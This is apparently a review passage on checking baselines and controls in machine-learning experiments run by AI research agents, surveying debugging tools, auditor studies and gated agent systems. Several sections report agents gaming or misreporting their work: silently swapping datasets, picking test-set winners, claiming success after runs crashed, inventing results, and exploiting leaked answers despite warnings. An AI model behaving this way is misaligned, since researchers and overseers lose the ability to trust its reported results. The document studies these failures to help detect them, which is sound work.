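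The choice of test also changed the baseline's score. The public leaderboard had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but the baseline needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's own test. GPT-5.5's best recipe took 3,234 steps, which is 56 fewer than the retested baseline but only 16 fewer than the leaderboard's figure. Rerunning the baseline under the new rules avoided comparing results from two different tests.

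### When no reference score exists

If a dataset is new and has no published scores, the researcher can first run the same code on a dataset that has them, then change only the data. If the model reaches the published score on the older dataset, the training code probably works, though its settings may still be poor for the new data. The researcher can also train an independent implementation and compare the two. A simple, well-understood model, such as a linear regression, can provide a rough lower bound, although a more complex baseline doesn't always beat it.

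Testing an algorithm on a small problem with a known solution can reveal errors in it. In one of Prime Intellect's runs, an agent based on Kimi K3 tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.788, compared with about 3.31 for the existing recipe. The agent then used SOAP to move a matrix towards a known target. After 400 steps, SOAP had a relative error of 0.79, while plain gradient descent had reached 0.008.

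The agent found that SOAP's steps were almost at right angles to the gradient. SOAP regularly changes its coordinates, and the agent's code was carrying over a running average of squared gradients that no longer fitted the new ones. Rebuilding this average brought the loss in the real task down to 3.571. The agent still rejected SOAP, which was reasonable under time pressure, but the result of an untuned first version is little evidence of how well SOAP can do. If SOAP had been the baseline in a paper, the original loss of 4.788 would have made almost any competing method look good. Prime Intellect reports that other, weaker models treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea, and that Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of its own scaling bugs.

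If none of these options works, the verdict should be that the baseline's soundness is unknown. Wen and colleagues' system follows this rule by reporting a comparison it can't complete as inconclusive, never as a pass. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no independent implementation, so the system compared different settings of the same code. It recorded the results without a verdict because this comparison would not reveal a bug shared by all the settings.

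### Equal tuning

A baseline that matches its reference result may still be undertuned if the original researchers spent little effort on it or if the new data requires different settings. The final step is to tune both arms with the same number of trials, the same validation data, and search ranges that suit each method. If the best learning rate is at the edge of its range, the range was too narrow.

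An automatic search like that of Melis and colleagues takes too much compute for most large models. A first test that needs less compute is to train the baseline twice more, once with three times the learning rate and once with a third of it. If either run beats the original by more than the noise, the baseline needs a proper search. If neither does, the evidence is weaker, because other settings may still be wrong.

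Settings also go out of date when the rest of a recipe changes. In the Prime Intellect runs, Claude Opus 5 retested an optimizer setting under its newer recipe, and a different value produced a new record. An agent that keeps retuning its method but not the baseline will gradually make the comparison unfair.

### TrainCheck: rules learned from sound runs

Several tools automate parts of this procedure. One is TrainCheck, which learns rules from training programs that work and checks whether a new program breaks them. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues introduced it in *Training with Confidence* (2025). Many teams still rely on loss and accuracy, which Jiang and Huang call coarse and noisy signals in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026), a talk on TrainCheck.

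TrainCheck first records the function calls in the sound programs and the changes to their models and optimizers. It then forms rules by filling in templates such as "A must happen during B" or "these two values must be equal". One such rule is that an optimizer step must change the model's weights. Finally, it looks for conditions that separate the cases where a rule holds from those where it doesn't, and drops the rule if it finds none.

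The training of the language model BLOOM-176B shows why these conditions matter. The model was trained on 384 graphics processors, which held separate parts of most layers but full copies of a few small ones. A bug made the copies drift apart, and nobody noticed for ten days because the loss looked normal. The rule that weights must match across processors holds only for the copied layers. In the example programs, it failed for 38 pairs of weights for every pair that matched, so a tool that kept only frequent patterns would have discarded it. TrainCheck kept the rule along with its condition, and in a reproduction of the bug it detected the fault one iteration after it began.

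Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them within one iteration. Detectors that monitored loss, accuracy and gradient size together found two. Of the two errors that TrainCheck missed, one made training stop too early and the other left some weights out of the saved model. Either could easily ruin a baseline, but comparing the baseline's score with a reference score might catch it.

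The researchers measured false alarms on 63 programs without known bugs. The false-positive rate was below 2% when TrainCheck had learned from five or six similar programs, and below 5% with two or three. The rate appears to be the share of rules that fire wrongly, so a run with 100 rules could still produce a false alarm or two. Rules also transferred well between types of task. Only one of the four types tested had a clearly higher false-positive rate when the researchers applied its rules to the others (2.62% instead of 0.65%). A report on a real bug can still contain many irrelevant violations. In one case, 48 of 100 violations were irrelevant, including 26 about a missing function that the model was never meant to use.

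Checking 100 TrainCheck rules typically slowed training by less than 2%, though one toy program took 1.6 times as long. TrainCheck can't analyse code compiled with torch.compile. It also doesn't check choices such as the learning rate, so it won't detect that a baseline is undertuned.

### TheDeepChecker: conditions before, during and after a small fit

TheDeepChecker, a tool for TensorFlow programs, uses rules written by people. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, collected them from textbooks, expert advice and reported bugs. Before training, the tool checks the scaling of the data, the first loss and the initial weights. For layers with the common ReLU activation, which turns negative values into zero, the weights' variance should be about 2 divided by the number of inputs. It also measures how evenly the labels are spread:

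balance = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

Here pₖ is the share of class k. The result is 1 when the classes are equal in size and 0 when there is only one class. The tool warns when the result is below 0.5, so the earlier example with shares of 90% and 10%, which scores 0.325 / 0.693 = 0.47, would trigger the warning.

The second phase fits a single batch and monitors the network's internal values. The last phase covers checks that require longer training or comparing several trained models.

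Normal training is erratic, so a rule that reacted to every odd value would raise constant false alarms. TheDeepChecker therefore reports a problem only if it persists over several recent steps. It reports a ReLU layer as dead only if more than half of its units have output almost only zeros over the last ten steps. A quantity counts as diverging if it at least doubles at every step for several steps in a row. This rule can miss fast growth, since a value that grows by a factor of 1.9 per step would be about 25 times as large after five steps without triggering it. Users can change the thresholds.

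Ben Braiek and Khomh tested TheDeepChecker on programs with planted faults and on 20 real faulty programs, half from Stack Overflow and half from GitHub. The test was broader than the one in *TFCheck* (2019), which presented a forerunner of the tool and used 15 programs. TheDeepChecker identified unstable training more accurately than Amazon's SageMaker Debugger, which applies rules to training logs, and covered more kinds of bugs.

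### torchtest2: one model and one batch

The PyTorch library torchtest2 runs up to 18 checks on one batch, including the first three steps of the procedure, in a median of one second. It doesn't need correct example programs or a full training run.

One of its less familiar checks is to replace the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and confirm that the predictions for all the other examples stay the same. This exposed a bug in a public version of the image classifier GCViT that made its prediction for each image depend on the other images in the batch. A researcher who used this version as a baseline could have got a different score just by changing the batch size.

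The tool's developer planted 17 kinds of bugs in 103 models and used the results to improve the tool. He then stopped changing it and tested it on 191 models from families not used in development. It caught 78% of 2,561 faulty versions (95% confidence interval 75% to 80%), counting only cases in which the healthy model had passed. A monitor that tracked 100 training steps caught 48%, and a test of fitting one batch caught 22%. As a negative control, the developer also made a harmless change to 190 of the models, and the tool reported no new failure in any of them.

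Eleven of the 191 unmodified models (6%) failed at least one check, and 14 did when the test used three seeds. Eight of those 14 had a real peculiarity, such as ignoring the attention mask. Another five failures were false alarms, and the last occurred because the developer had shrunk the model for the test. Warnings appeared for 18% of models and are most useful when they follow a change to the program.

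The 78% applies to bugs inside the model, where the tool can detect them. Only three of the nine silent Stack Overflow bugs mentioned earlier were of this kind, as were three of the 18 errors that TrainCheck's developers have published, which makes six of 27, or 22%. The developer could test five of those six, and the tool flagged all five. The other 21 bugs were in places such as the data pipeline, the training loop or the communication between processors.

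### The wrong data and the wrong baseline

A baseline can pass all six steps even if it was trained on the wrong data. If a program loads an old version of a dataset or the wrong language, the first loss will be normal, the weights will change and the model will do better than guessing. It may even reach the reference score if the test data comes from the same wrong source. In one of the errors that Jiang and colleagues studied, the program enlarged images to 1,024 pixels a side instead of 224, and the loss and accuracy kept changing.

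Finding such faults requires checking the data itself, for example by comparing file fingerprints, row counts and a few examples with the dataset's documentation. Wen and colleagues go further and compare every training example, as the model receives it, with one built from the official files. The inputs to the two arms also need comparing. The LSTM that MiniMax-M3 used for energy forecasts could have trained well on its inputs, but only the model it was compared with received the energy use of previous hours.

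A baseline can pass all of these checks and still not be worth beating. A ten-year-old recommender may use the right data, be carefully tuned and match its published score exactly, yet perform worse than a list of the most popular items. Someone who knows the field has to ask which method a practitioner would otherwise use, and whether a simpler one would do as well.

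## Can an outside auditor find a broken control that the agent missed?

If an agent never tested its baseline, an outside auditor can still search its paper, code and logs for a fault. The auditor is often another language model, because agents write papers faster than people can check them.

Which broken controls an auditor can find depends on whether it receives the paper, the code, or the logs. If a control that should have run without a memory component ran with it, and the agent believed memory was off, the paper will describe a control without memory, and the similar scores in both arms will look like a real null result. The code will contain the line that always turns memory on, and the logs may show the control using it. A baseline that barely trained is easier to catch from the paper, provided that the paper reports its score and the auditor knows what such a model usually scores.

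### Four faults, with and without the records

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the records help. They studied two open-source systems that take research from an idea to a paper, Agent Laboratory and the second version of Sakana's AI Scientist, and looked for four faults:

- inappropriate benchmark selection, which means testing on datasets that make good results easy
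- leakage of test data into training
- metric misuse, which means reporting whichever measure looks best
- post-hoc selection, which means trying many experiments on the test data and reporting the winner

The researchers invented a task so that the models could not have seen it before. Each example was a string of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule accepted or rejected. To test for leakage, they secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that has never seen these labels should score at most about 80% or 70%, respectively, so a higher score is suspicious.

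Four of the AI Scientist's 20 runs scored between 97% and 100% because the system had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated. Its papers sometimes didn't mention the replacement. This wasn't leakage as the researchers had defined it, but it also makes the comparison with the reference score invalid, because the two scores come from different datasets.

To test for post-hoc selection, Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the one with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist picked that experiment in 49% of 200 trials after the reversal, and never before it. The AI Scientist also favoured easy datasets when it could see the reference scores, while Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list. Neither system appeared to choose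 metrics because they gave favourable results. But Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions listed first, and the AI Scientist sometimes replaced the specified metrics with others.

The researchers then built an auditor from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model from 2025. For each fault, the auditor judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault, once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code. In the table, recall is the share of faulty projects that the auditor flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound projects that it flagged.

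| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, full records | Recall, full records | False-positive rate, full records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

The auditor learned almost nothing from the papers, since its accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. It did best on benchmark selection, probably because a paper has to name its datasets. Giving it the records improved its accuracy on every fault, most of all on leakage.

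Luo and colleagues report p-values below one in ten million for all four faults, but the counts in the table give a p-value of about 0.002 for benchmark selection. The auditor was right on 115 of 200 projects without the records and 145 of 200 with them, which is still good evidence that the records help.

A larger concern is that the leaks were planted. Neither system had leaked test data on its own, so the researchers edited finished code to add the test set to the training set, and changed the logs to match. They mention no changes to the papers. If the papers stayed the same, they contained no trace of the leak, and an auditor reading only the paper could not have beaten chance. A real leak would usually have raised the reported score, which might have made a good auditor suspicious. The edited logs may also have made the leak easier to find than a natural one. The jump from 45.5% to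 80.0% therefore probably exaggerates how much the records help auditors detect leakage, though the records also helped with post-hoc selection, which did not need to be planted.

The auditor also had an easier job than most. It was told which fault to look for and how to recognise it, whereas someone who suspects a broken control rarely knows which of many faults it has. But current models are much stronger than the one in this test.

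### How many flags are true?

Half of the projects in the leakage test had a leak. With full records, the auditor flagged 83% of those and 22% of the others, so about 79% of its flags were true. This share, called precision, falls sharply when faults are rarer:

precision = (share broken × recall) / (share broken × recall + share sound × false-positive rate)

Suppose that 10% of experiments have a leak and the auditor performs as it did in the test:

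full records: (0.10 × 0.83) / (0.10 × 0.83 + 0.90 × 0.22) = 0.083 / 0.281 = 29.5%

paper alone: (0.10 × 0.47) / (0.10 × 0.47 + 0.90 × 0.56) = 0.047 / 0.551 = 8.5%

Out of 1,000 experiments, the auditor with full records flags 281, but 198 of those are sound. The auditor with only the papers flags 551, and these are slightly less likely to have leaks than experiments picked at random.

The audit with full records is still useful. Only 17 of the 719 experiments it doesn't flag (2.4%) have a leak. A person who checked the 281 flagged experiments would find 83 of the 100 leaks while reading less than a third of the experiments.

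Better recall would improve precision only slightly. If the auditor found 99% of the leaks but still flagged 22% of sound experiments, a third of its flags would be correct. If it kept its recall at 83% but flagged only 2% of sound experiments, 82% of its flags would be correct.

Another option is to audit the flagged experiments a second time. If the second audit had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, 61% of the experiments flagged twice would have a leak, but the two audits together would miss 31 of the 100. A second run of the same model would probably repeat many of the first's mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

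### A judge that could open the files

Fei and colleagues compared two automated judges with human experts on 50 of the trajectories in AutoResearchEval. One judge, Claude Opus 5, read the transcript and answered in a single call. The other was an agent that also had the code, logs, data and final report, and could run programs. For each trajectory, the judges had to decide which of the 45 failure patterns were present.

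Simple agreement is misleading here because most patterns are absent from most trajectories, so a judge that often answers "absent" will agree with the experts by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement one would expect if both sides gave their answers at random but kept their usual shares of "present" and "absent". Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The agent judge agreed with the experts on 92.1% of decisions, and its reported kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 68.4%:

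κ = (0.921 − 0.684) / (1 − 0.684) = 0.75

| Judge | Agreement | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, transcript only | 84.6% | 70.2% | 63.5% | 0.53 |
| Agent with all files | 92.1% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 0.75 |

Three human experts reached a kappa of 0.85 with one another after five rounds of refining the definitions, so the agent judge came fairly close to human agreement. It still missed about a fifth of the patterns the experts found, and about one in seven of its labels was wrong according to the experts.

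Fei and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs access to the files to find failures that are invisible in the transcript. That is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of file access. The agent judge also followed a detailed rubric, worked in many steps, and had to redo any analysis that an automated checker rejected. Running the same agent judge on the transcript alone would show how much of the improvement came from the files.

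### ABE-Ralph's contract

An auditor has less to guess when it knows in advance what the experiment should contain. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ABE-Ralph, a system built on this idea. It has an agent reproduce a published machine-learning paper, then checks the result against a contract that a language model wrote from the paper.

One of the contracts covers DPR, a neural method for finding the text passage that answers a question. The baseline is BM25, an older formula that matches words. In abridged form, the contract reads:

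```
target_method:   Dense Passage Retriever (DPR)
baselines:       BM25
datasets:        NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA
recall_at_20:    0.78  (acceptable: 0.73 to 0.80)
tolerance:       0.05
success:         DPR must outperform BM25 on all primary metrics
```

The full version also limits time and hardware and lists conditions that count as failure. A contract can also require specific program components.

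The agent first reads the contract and looks for the real datasets, and the system is meant to block synthetic substitutes. It then finds reference code, writes a plan for the program and tries it on five to ten samples. After the full run, the agent writes a report comparing the results with the contract, and it can make several rounds of repairs. If the computer runs out of memory, the agent is allowed to process fewer images at once but not to shrink them, because shrinking them would change the experiment.

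Yu and colleagues ran 30 reproductions this way and found shortcuts in 17. They sorted the shortcuts into five types, and a run could have several:

| Type | What the agent does | Example | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method integrity collapse | Replaces or omits the core of the method | A text lookup stands in for a text generator | 5 |
| Silent protocol degradation | Changes the training or testing without permission | A summarisation model trains from scratch after its pretrained weights fail to download | 6 |
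| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | Runs the experiment at so small a scale that the ranking reverses | A simple image model beats the full one | 4 |
| Quantitative key mismatch | Saves correct numbers under the wrong name | "acc" instead of "accuracy" | 2 |
| Incomplete execution | Stops early but claims full validation | The baseline for an image generator never runs | 16 |

The key mismatch is a clerical error that doesn't affect the science. Several of the other cases directly involve controls. In a reproduction of SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images, the baselines were queued but never ran. In another run, all nine experiments on continuous-control tasks crashed, but the report still claimed success on such tasks, based on the result from a simpler task.

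### What the three checks examine

The numerical check compares the reproduction with the published paper. Let m_t be the score of the method, m_b the score of the baseline, and let an asterisk mark the published values. The reproduction passes if both of these hold:

sign(m_t − m_b) = sign(m_t* − m_b*)

|m_t − m_t*| / |m_t*| ≤ ε

The method must beat the baseline if it did so in the paper, and its score must be within a tolerance ε of the published one. Neither condition requires the baseline to reach its own published score. Suppose BM25 should find the right passage 60% of the time but finds it only 5% of the time because most of its index is missing. If DPR scores 0.77, it beats BM25 and is within 1.3% of its expected 0.78, so the reproduction passes even though its control is badly broken. A third condition, that the baseline's score also be within ε of its published one (|m_b − m_b*|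 / |m_b*| ≤ ε), would catch this, since BM25's score is 92% too low.

In the logical check, a language model acting as a senior reviewer judges whether the work supports the paper's claims. This is meant to catch answers the agent wrote directly into the program, among other tricks. The structural check parses the program and looks for the components named in the contract. It also compares the program's call graph, a map of which functions call which, with that of the reference code. The structural check should expose a lookup that has replaced a neural network, but not a network trained with far too low a learning rate.

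The pseudocode in the paper's appendix does less than described, and an auditor built from it would examine the control less than any other part of the experiment. The numerical check confirms only that a results file exists and has an entry for each dataset and for the method. It doesn't compare scores or look for the baseline, and the procedure that combines the three checks doesn't use its result. The logical check gives the reviewer only the claims and the agent's report, the kind of evidence that misled Trehan and Chopra's evaluation agents. The structural check covers the components of the method under test but not those of the baseline.

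### Does ABE-Ralph's evaluation show that the checks work?

Yu and colleagues report that ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100, against 51.0 for Claude Code with equivalent instructions. But this score combines the program's layout, crashes, rigour and completeness, so it measures how well the agent reproduced a paper, not how many faults the checks found.

They also removed the checks one at a time. The average score was 44.2 with all of them. It fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the structural one and 5.5 without the logical one. According to the appendix, removing a check meant deleting the related instructions from the agent's prompts. The experiment therefore shows that asking an agent to audit its work deeply may improve the work, but not whether the audit detects broken controls.

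Testing detection requires experiments with known faults, so that misses and false alarms can be counted. Yu and colleagues don't report such a test. They call 13 of the 30 runs clean because those runs passed the checks, but those runs could contain faults that the checks missed. Their descriptions of the faults are also not always consistent. In the main text, they describe one case as the agent replacing a failed text generator with a lookup, but in the appendix they describe it as a generator that answered from memory when its search failed.

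The 17 runs with shortcuts are still informative, because the agents took shortcuts even under a written contract. Yu and colleagues' taxonomy is a helpful list of what to look for, but their auditor's accuracy is unknown.

### From 30% to 99% of planted errors

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) tested detection directly in *Verifying the Verifiers*, though in economics. Their project used AI to generate 1,000 papers on the effects of public policies, far more than they could pay experts to review. They wrote a codebook of errors, the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED), and measured how many of these errors language models could find.

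The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026, the best models found about five in six. In July, Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%, on papers with one planted error each. The cheapest way to find half of the errors cost about one-ninetieth as much as it had a year earlier.

This is rapid progress, but a verifier can reach high recall by flagging nearly everything. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert help judge whether the flags were valid, but they evaluated precision using Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when they chose it. There is therefore no precision figure for the model that reached 99% recall. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show which papers didn't need human review.

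Recall fell when a paper contained several errors, and agents' work normally does. Fei and colleagues' judge found about 16 problems per trajectory, so a broken baseline will usually be one of many problems.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. An error inserted into a finished paper can contradict the rest of it, for example if the text gives an effect of 15 percentage points and a table gives 1.5. A silently broken baseline produces no such contradiction, because its low score is the same in the log, the table and the abstract. Tests that use planted errors also leave out kinds of fault that nobody has thought of yet.

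*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) presents *SPOT*, the best-known test on natural errors, though it is now old. The dataset consists of 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, all of which the papers' authors and reviewers had missed. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors with a precision of 6.1%, and models that repeated the task eight times rarely found the same errors again. The precision may slightly understate the models' performance, since a flag counts as false if it points to a real error that nobody has reported.

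Early reasoning models found about 30% of the planted errors in CRED and at most 21% of the natural ones in SPOT. The tests cover different fields and kinds of error, but if the gap between these results roughly reflects how much easier planted errors are to find, better models account for most of the rise to 99%. Running a current model on SPOT would help settle this.

### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

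False alarms are easiest to overlook when an audit is large. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examined a widely shared audit by Claude Opus 5.5. The audit's publisher claimed that it had covered 50,000 papers and found nearly 1,000 major errors. The audit only screened most of these papers for signs such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot phrases, and it found very little. The 872 "major errors" came from 659 papers that it examined in detail, about 1.3 per paper.

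Durrett, a computer scientist, asked a colleague, the University of Virginia astrophysicist Paul Torrey, about some of the errors the audit listed. Torrey looked at papers he knew. In the first case, the paper stated that simulations of how a galaxy's mass relates to its heavy-element content matched observations. According to the audit, the match depended on mixing different calibrations, the methods for working out a galaxy's composition from its light. Torrey thought the paper's wording was perhaps generous but the evidence supported it. He also found that the audit's correction relied on one calibration that astronomers generally avoid.

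Durrett concludes that many of the listed errors are the AI's own mistakes and that experts spotted them quickly. A few papers that one expert happened to know aren't enough to estimate a false-positive rate, and some of the 872 may well be real. But the example resembles what the arithmetic predicts when faults are rare, which is that most flags fall on sound work and people have to spend time clearing it.

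Results from mathematics are more favourable. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen published papers in his areas of interest. It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. One was in a proof from his own 2023 paper, which he had already wondered about. Five out of five is a small sample, compatible with a true precision as low as 48%, and it doesn't show how many mistakes the AI missed.

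Differences in the evidence may partly explain why the two cases differ. A published proof contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it, and a wrong step is wrong regardless of how anyone interprets the wording, whereas whether a simulation "matches" observations is a matter of degree. A paper with a broken baseline also leaves out evidence, but the auditor can often resolve the question by running a test.

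Running code on a large scale also produces many flags. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) used a language model to rerun the calculations from 4,452 economics papers and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 (78%) of the articles or their appendices. A discrepancy can be far less serious than an error in the conclusion, and a flag that most papers receive doesn't help a reader decide which ones to distrust.

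### Criticisms turned into programs

Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a trial that gives more direct evidence on running the code. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. Torres (2026) reports in the newsletter issue *No. 036* that Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors published the results in November 2026 as *A Society of AI Scientists*.

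The agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews at about four cents each. Its referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, so the objections had some basis. But the agent editor said such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", and an editor who relied on them could hardly have told the broken drafts from the corrected ones.

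The code was much more revealing. While the referees were unavailable, the editor read the programs behind three submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious mismatch in each between what the code did and what the paper claimed. One program checked answers by looking them up in the answer key. Another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and the third overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, the result was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

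A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the submitted data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. Text-only criticism is therefore somewhat useful for raising suspicions, but nobody could have told by reading the criticisms which ones would overturn the conclusion.

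Auditors need controls of their own. In this study, the researchers tested 21 text-only judges on papers with scrambled words, a negative control that any competent reader should pass, and all 21 failed. Many of the agents also ran on the same families of models and so shared blind spots, so agreement among several auditors is less reassuring than it looks.

Maier calls the agents reliable checkers when they run the code. The evidence for their precision is good, because a program that overturns a result on the original data is hard to dismiss. The evidence for their recall is weaker, since Maier doesn't report how many faults these checks missed. Audits in the study also recomputed headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested, but that test would not catch a broken baseline. For example, it would not have caught the agents' mistake when they plotted thousands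 of rate-limit errors, which occur when a program calls a service too often, as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

Sometimes an auditor can't run the code. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* notes that data may be private, and that researchers may submit only a simplified demonstration because the full experiment takes too long. A run may also fail because of an error or because there isn't enough computing power. The audit therefore asks researchers to declare such limits in advance, and records separately whether the code ran, what problems the audit found and whether the results matched the paper.

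Even if everything runs, an auditor who only repeats the agent's comparison won't find a broken baseline. The auditor has to run something the agent did not, such as a persistence forecast or the baseline with its learning rate tripled.

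## How could agents be made or trained to validate their controls?

Outside auditors usually check an experiment after it is over, but developers can also try to make the agent validate its own baseline before it reports anything, by instructing it, adding a gate it must pass, or training it. Researchers have tested instructions directly and found mostly small effects. Several working systems use gates, but there is no published count of the broken controls those gates stopped. Training agents on planted baseline faults is still only a proposal, although related training has worked on a small model.

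### Telling agents to check

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut. In one task, the same entities, such as users or devices, appeared in the training and test data, so an agent could look up an entity's usual value instead of predicting it. In another, each test example had near-copies in the training data. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so an agent could reliably exceed 50% accuracy only by fitting the public test answers. Every shortcut raised the score on the public test but failed on a hidden one. The prompt asked for a good score, and in half of the runs it also included a rule warning against leakage, duplicates and overlapping entities.

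The rule lowered the share of runs that exploited the shortcut only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Most of the reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro exploited the shortcut slightly more often with the rule. The researchers also tried having agents judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it. Agents exploited the shortcut in 40 of 71 runs with this step (56.3%) and 35 of 63 runs without it (55.6%). These samples are small, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 16 percentage points to an increase of about 18.

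Among the runs that both judges classed as exploitation, six of the seven agents showed awareness of the problem at least 88% of the time, so the rule mostly covered something they had already noticed. It also conflicted with their main instruction to maximise the public score. A request for a fair comparison creates no such conflict, so instructions may work better in ordinary research.

One result is more encouraging for agents that check each other. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports five cases in which sub-agents invented or misrepresented results. The orchestrator, the agent that assigned the work, had explicit instructions to double-check it and caught all five. But five cases is a small sample, and there was no comparison with an orchestrator that lacked those instructions.

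Instructions can also help an agent choose its baselines. In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to plan the experiments for 300 published papers, and a judge model compared each plan with the real one. Average scores for the choice of baselines ranged from 1.59 to 2.29 out of 5, and web search made no significant difference to the total scores of five of the seven models. A staged workflow with explicit rules raised the combined score for datasets, baselines and metrics by 1.2 points out of 15. This helps with weak choices of baseline, but a well-chosen baseline can still break when the agent runs it.

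### "Act As a Real Researcher"

*Act As a Real Researcher* (June 2026) presents 82 tasks that are easy for human researchers but that agents often get wrong. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and harness on them. The best, Claude Opus 4.7 in a minimal harness called Mini-SWE-Agent, passed 68.3%.

In one task, an agent preparing a baseline experiment downloads a dataset with a script and compares the file's checksum, a fingerprint computed from its contents, with the one in the documentation. The documented checksum is that of the word "hello", so no real dataset could match it. The agent should report the mismatch in writing and leave the training program alone. An agent that always refused to train would pass, because the task has no version with a good dataset. The task is also easier than finding a silently broken baseline, because the instructions name the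 check and say what to do if it fails. Wang and colleagues do not give a separate pass rate for this task.

Other tasks are closer to the problem of broken controls. Wang and colleagues report results for 20 combinations of model and harness, including four with older models. Only 45% passed "baseline-inflation-detector", 45% passed "reproduction-audit" and 75% passed "silent-nan-hunter". In another task, the agent had to review a paper whose data were fabricated, with identical final digits in all the results. Only Opus 4.7 running in Claude Code noticed this. In a harness called Hermes Agent, the same model criticised smaller flaws instead. Each combination attempted each task once, so the difference between the two harnesses could be luck.

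### FARS: baselines first, but no test of the baselines

Gates do not depend on an agent choosing to follow advice. In the largest public trial of a research system with built-in gates, FARS produced 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, at about $1,120 per paper (Tang, Sun and colleagues, *FARS*, 2026).

A planning agent turns each research proposal into a contract with five types of work, in a fixed order: setting up the software, running the baselines, running the main experiments, deciding whether the method is effective, and further analysis. A program checks the contract's format and order. The harness then gives the experiment agent one item at a time. The experiment agent writes a plan for the item, and a separate review agent compares the plan with the proposal and sends it back until it is satisfactory. After the run, the experiment agent assesses its own results, and a program checks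 that the output is complete.

Running the baselines first is sensible because nobody can quietly leave them out after seeing the method's score. But Tang and colleagues describe no check that compares a baseline with its reference score. The only gate that acts on the results tests whether the method is effective, so a bad project can continue because its baseline was never trained, or a good one can be stopped because its control was contaminated.

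Volunteer researchers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of the papers, with access to the code and logs, and a language model sorted their criticisms. Weak baselines, including poorly chosen ones that ran correctly, came up in 30.1% of the reviews, faulty experimental design in 22.7%, and invented methods or baselines in 7.8%. Many problems therefore got past FARS's checks, but Tang and colleagues did not run FARS without the checks, so it is unclear how many problems they prevented.

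### Checks before an experiment runs

At the Chinese video company Kuaishou, agents adapt published recommendation methods to the company's systems. *From Trajectories to Evidence* (Zhuang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) describes two checkers that help vet each plan and program before it uses any of the limited budget for experiments. One looks for conflicts with the evidence and the constraints. The other, without seeing the draft, works out what the next step will need, and the harness then lists what the draft lacks. The agent repairs the draft and resubmits it. The agent and both checkers use the same model, GLM-5.2, but in separate contexts, so the checkers can't see the agent's reasoning.

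Of 15 proposals, 11 passed at the first attempt and all 15 after up to three repairs. An agent that keeps revising until a checker stops objecting will eventually pass, so this doesn't show that all 15 were correct. For code, the repair loop raised completeness from 92% to 97% and observability (whether a run can be inspected) from 67% to 100%, but alignment between the code and the proposal rose only from 50% to 52%. The checkers got missing parts added but did almost nothing to correct code that departed from the plan, which is how many controls break.

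After a run, the system applies four more gates. The code must do what the agent proposed, the run must finish, the comparison must follow the protocol, and the method must keep its defining mechanism. A run that fails any of these gates cannot support a lasting claim. The system withheld five of 14 candidate claims, for reasons such as insufficient or confounded evidence. Zhuang and colleagues did not compare the system with a plain agent, and they acknowledge that a checker based on the same model may share the agent's blind spots.

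They also had their agents reproduce five published models on a public set of Amazon product reviews. The baseline was a factorization machine (FM), an older method. The score was AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

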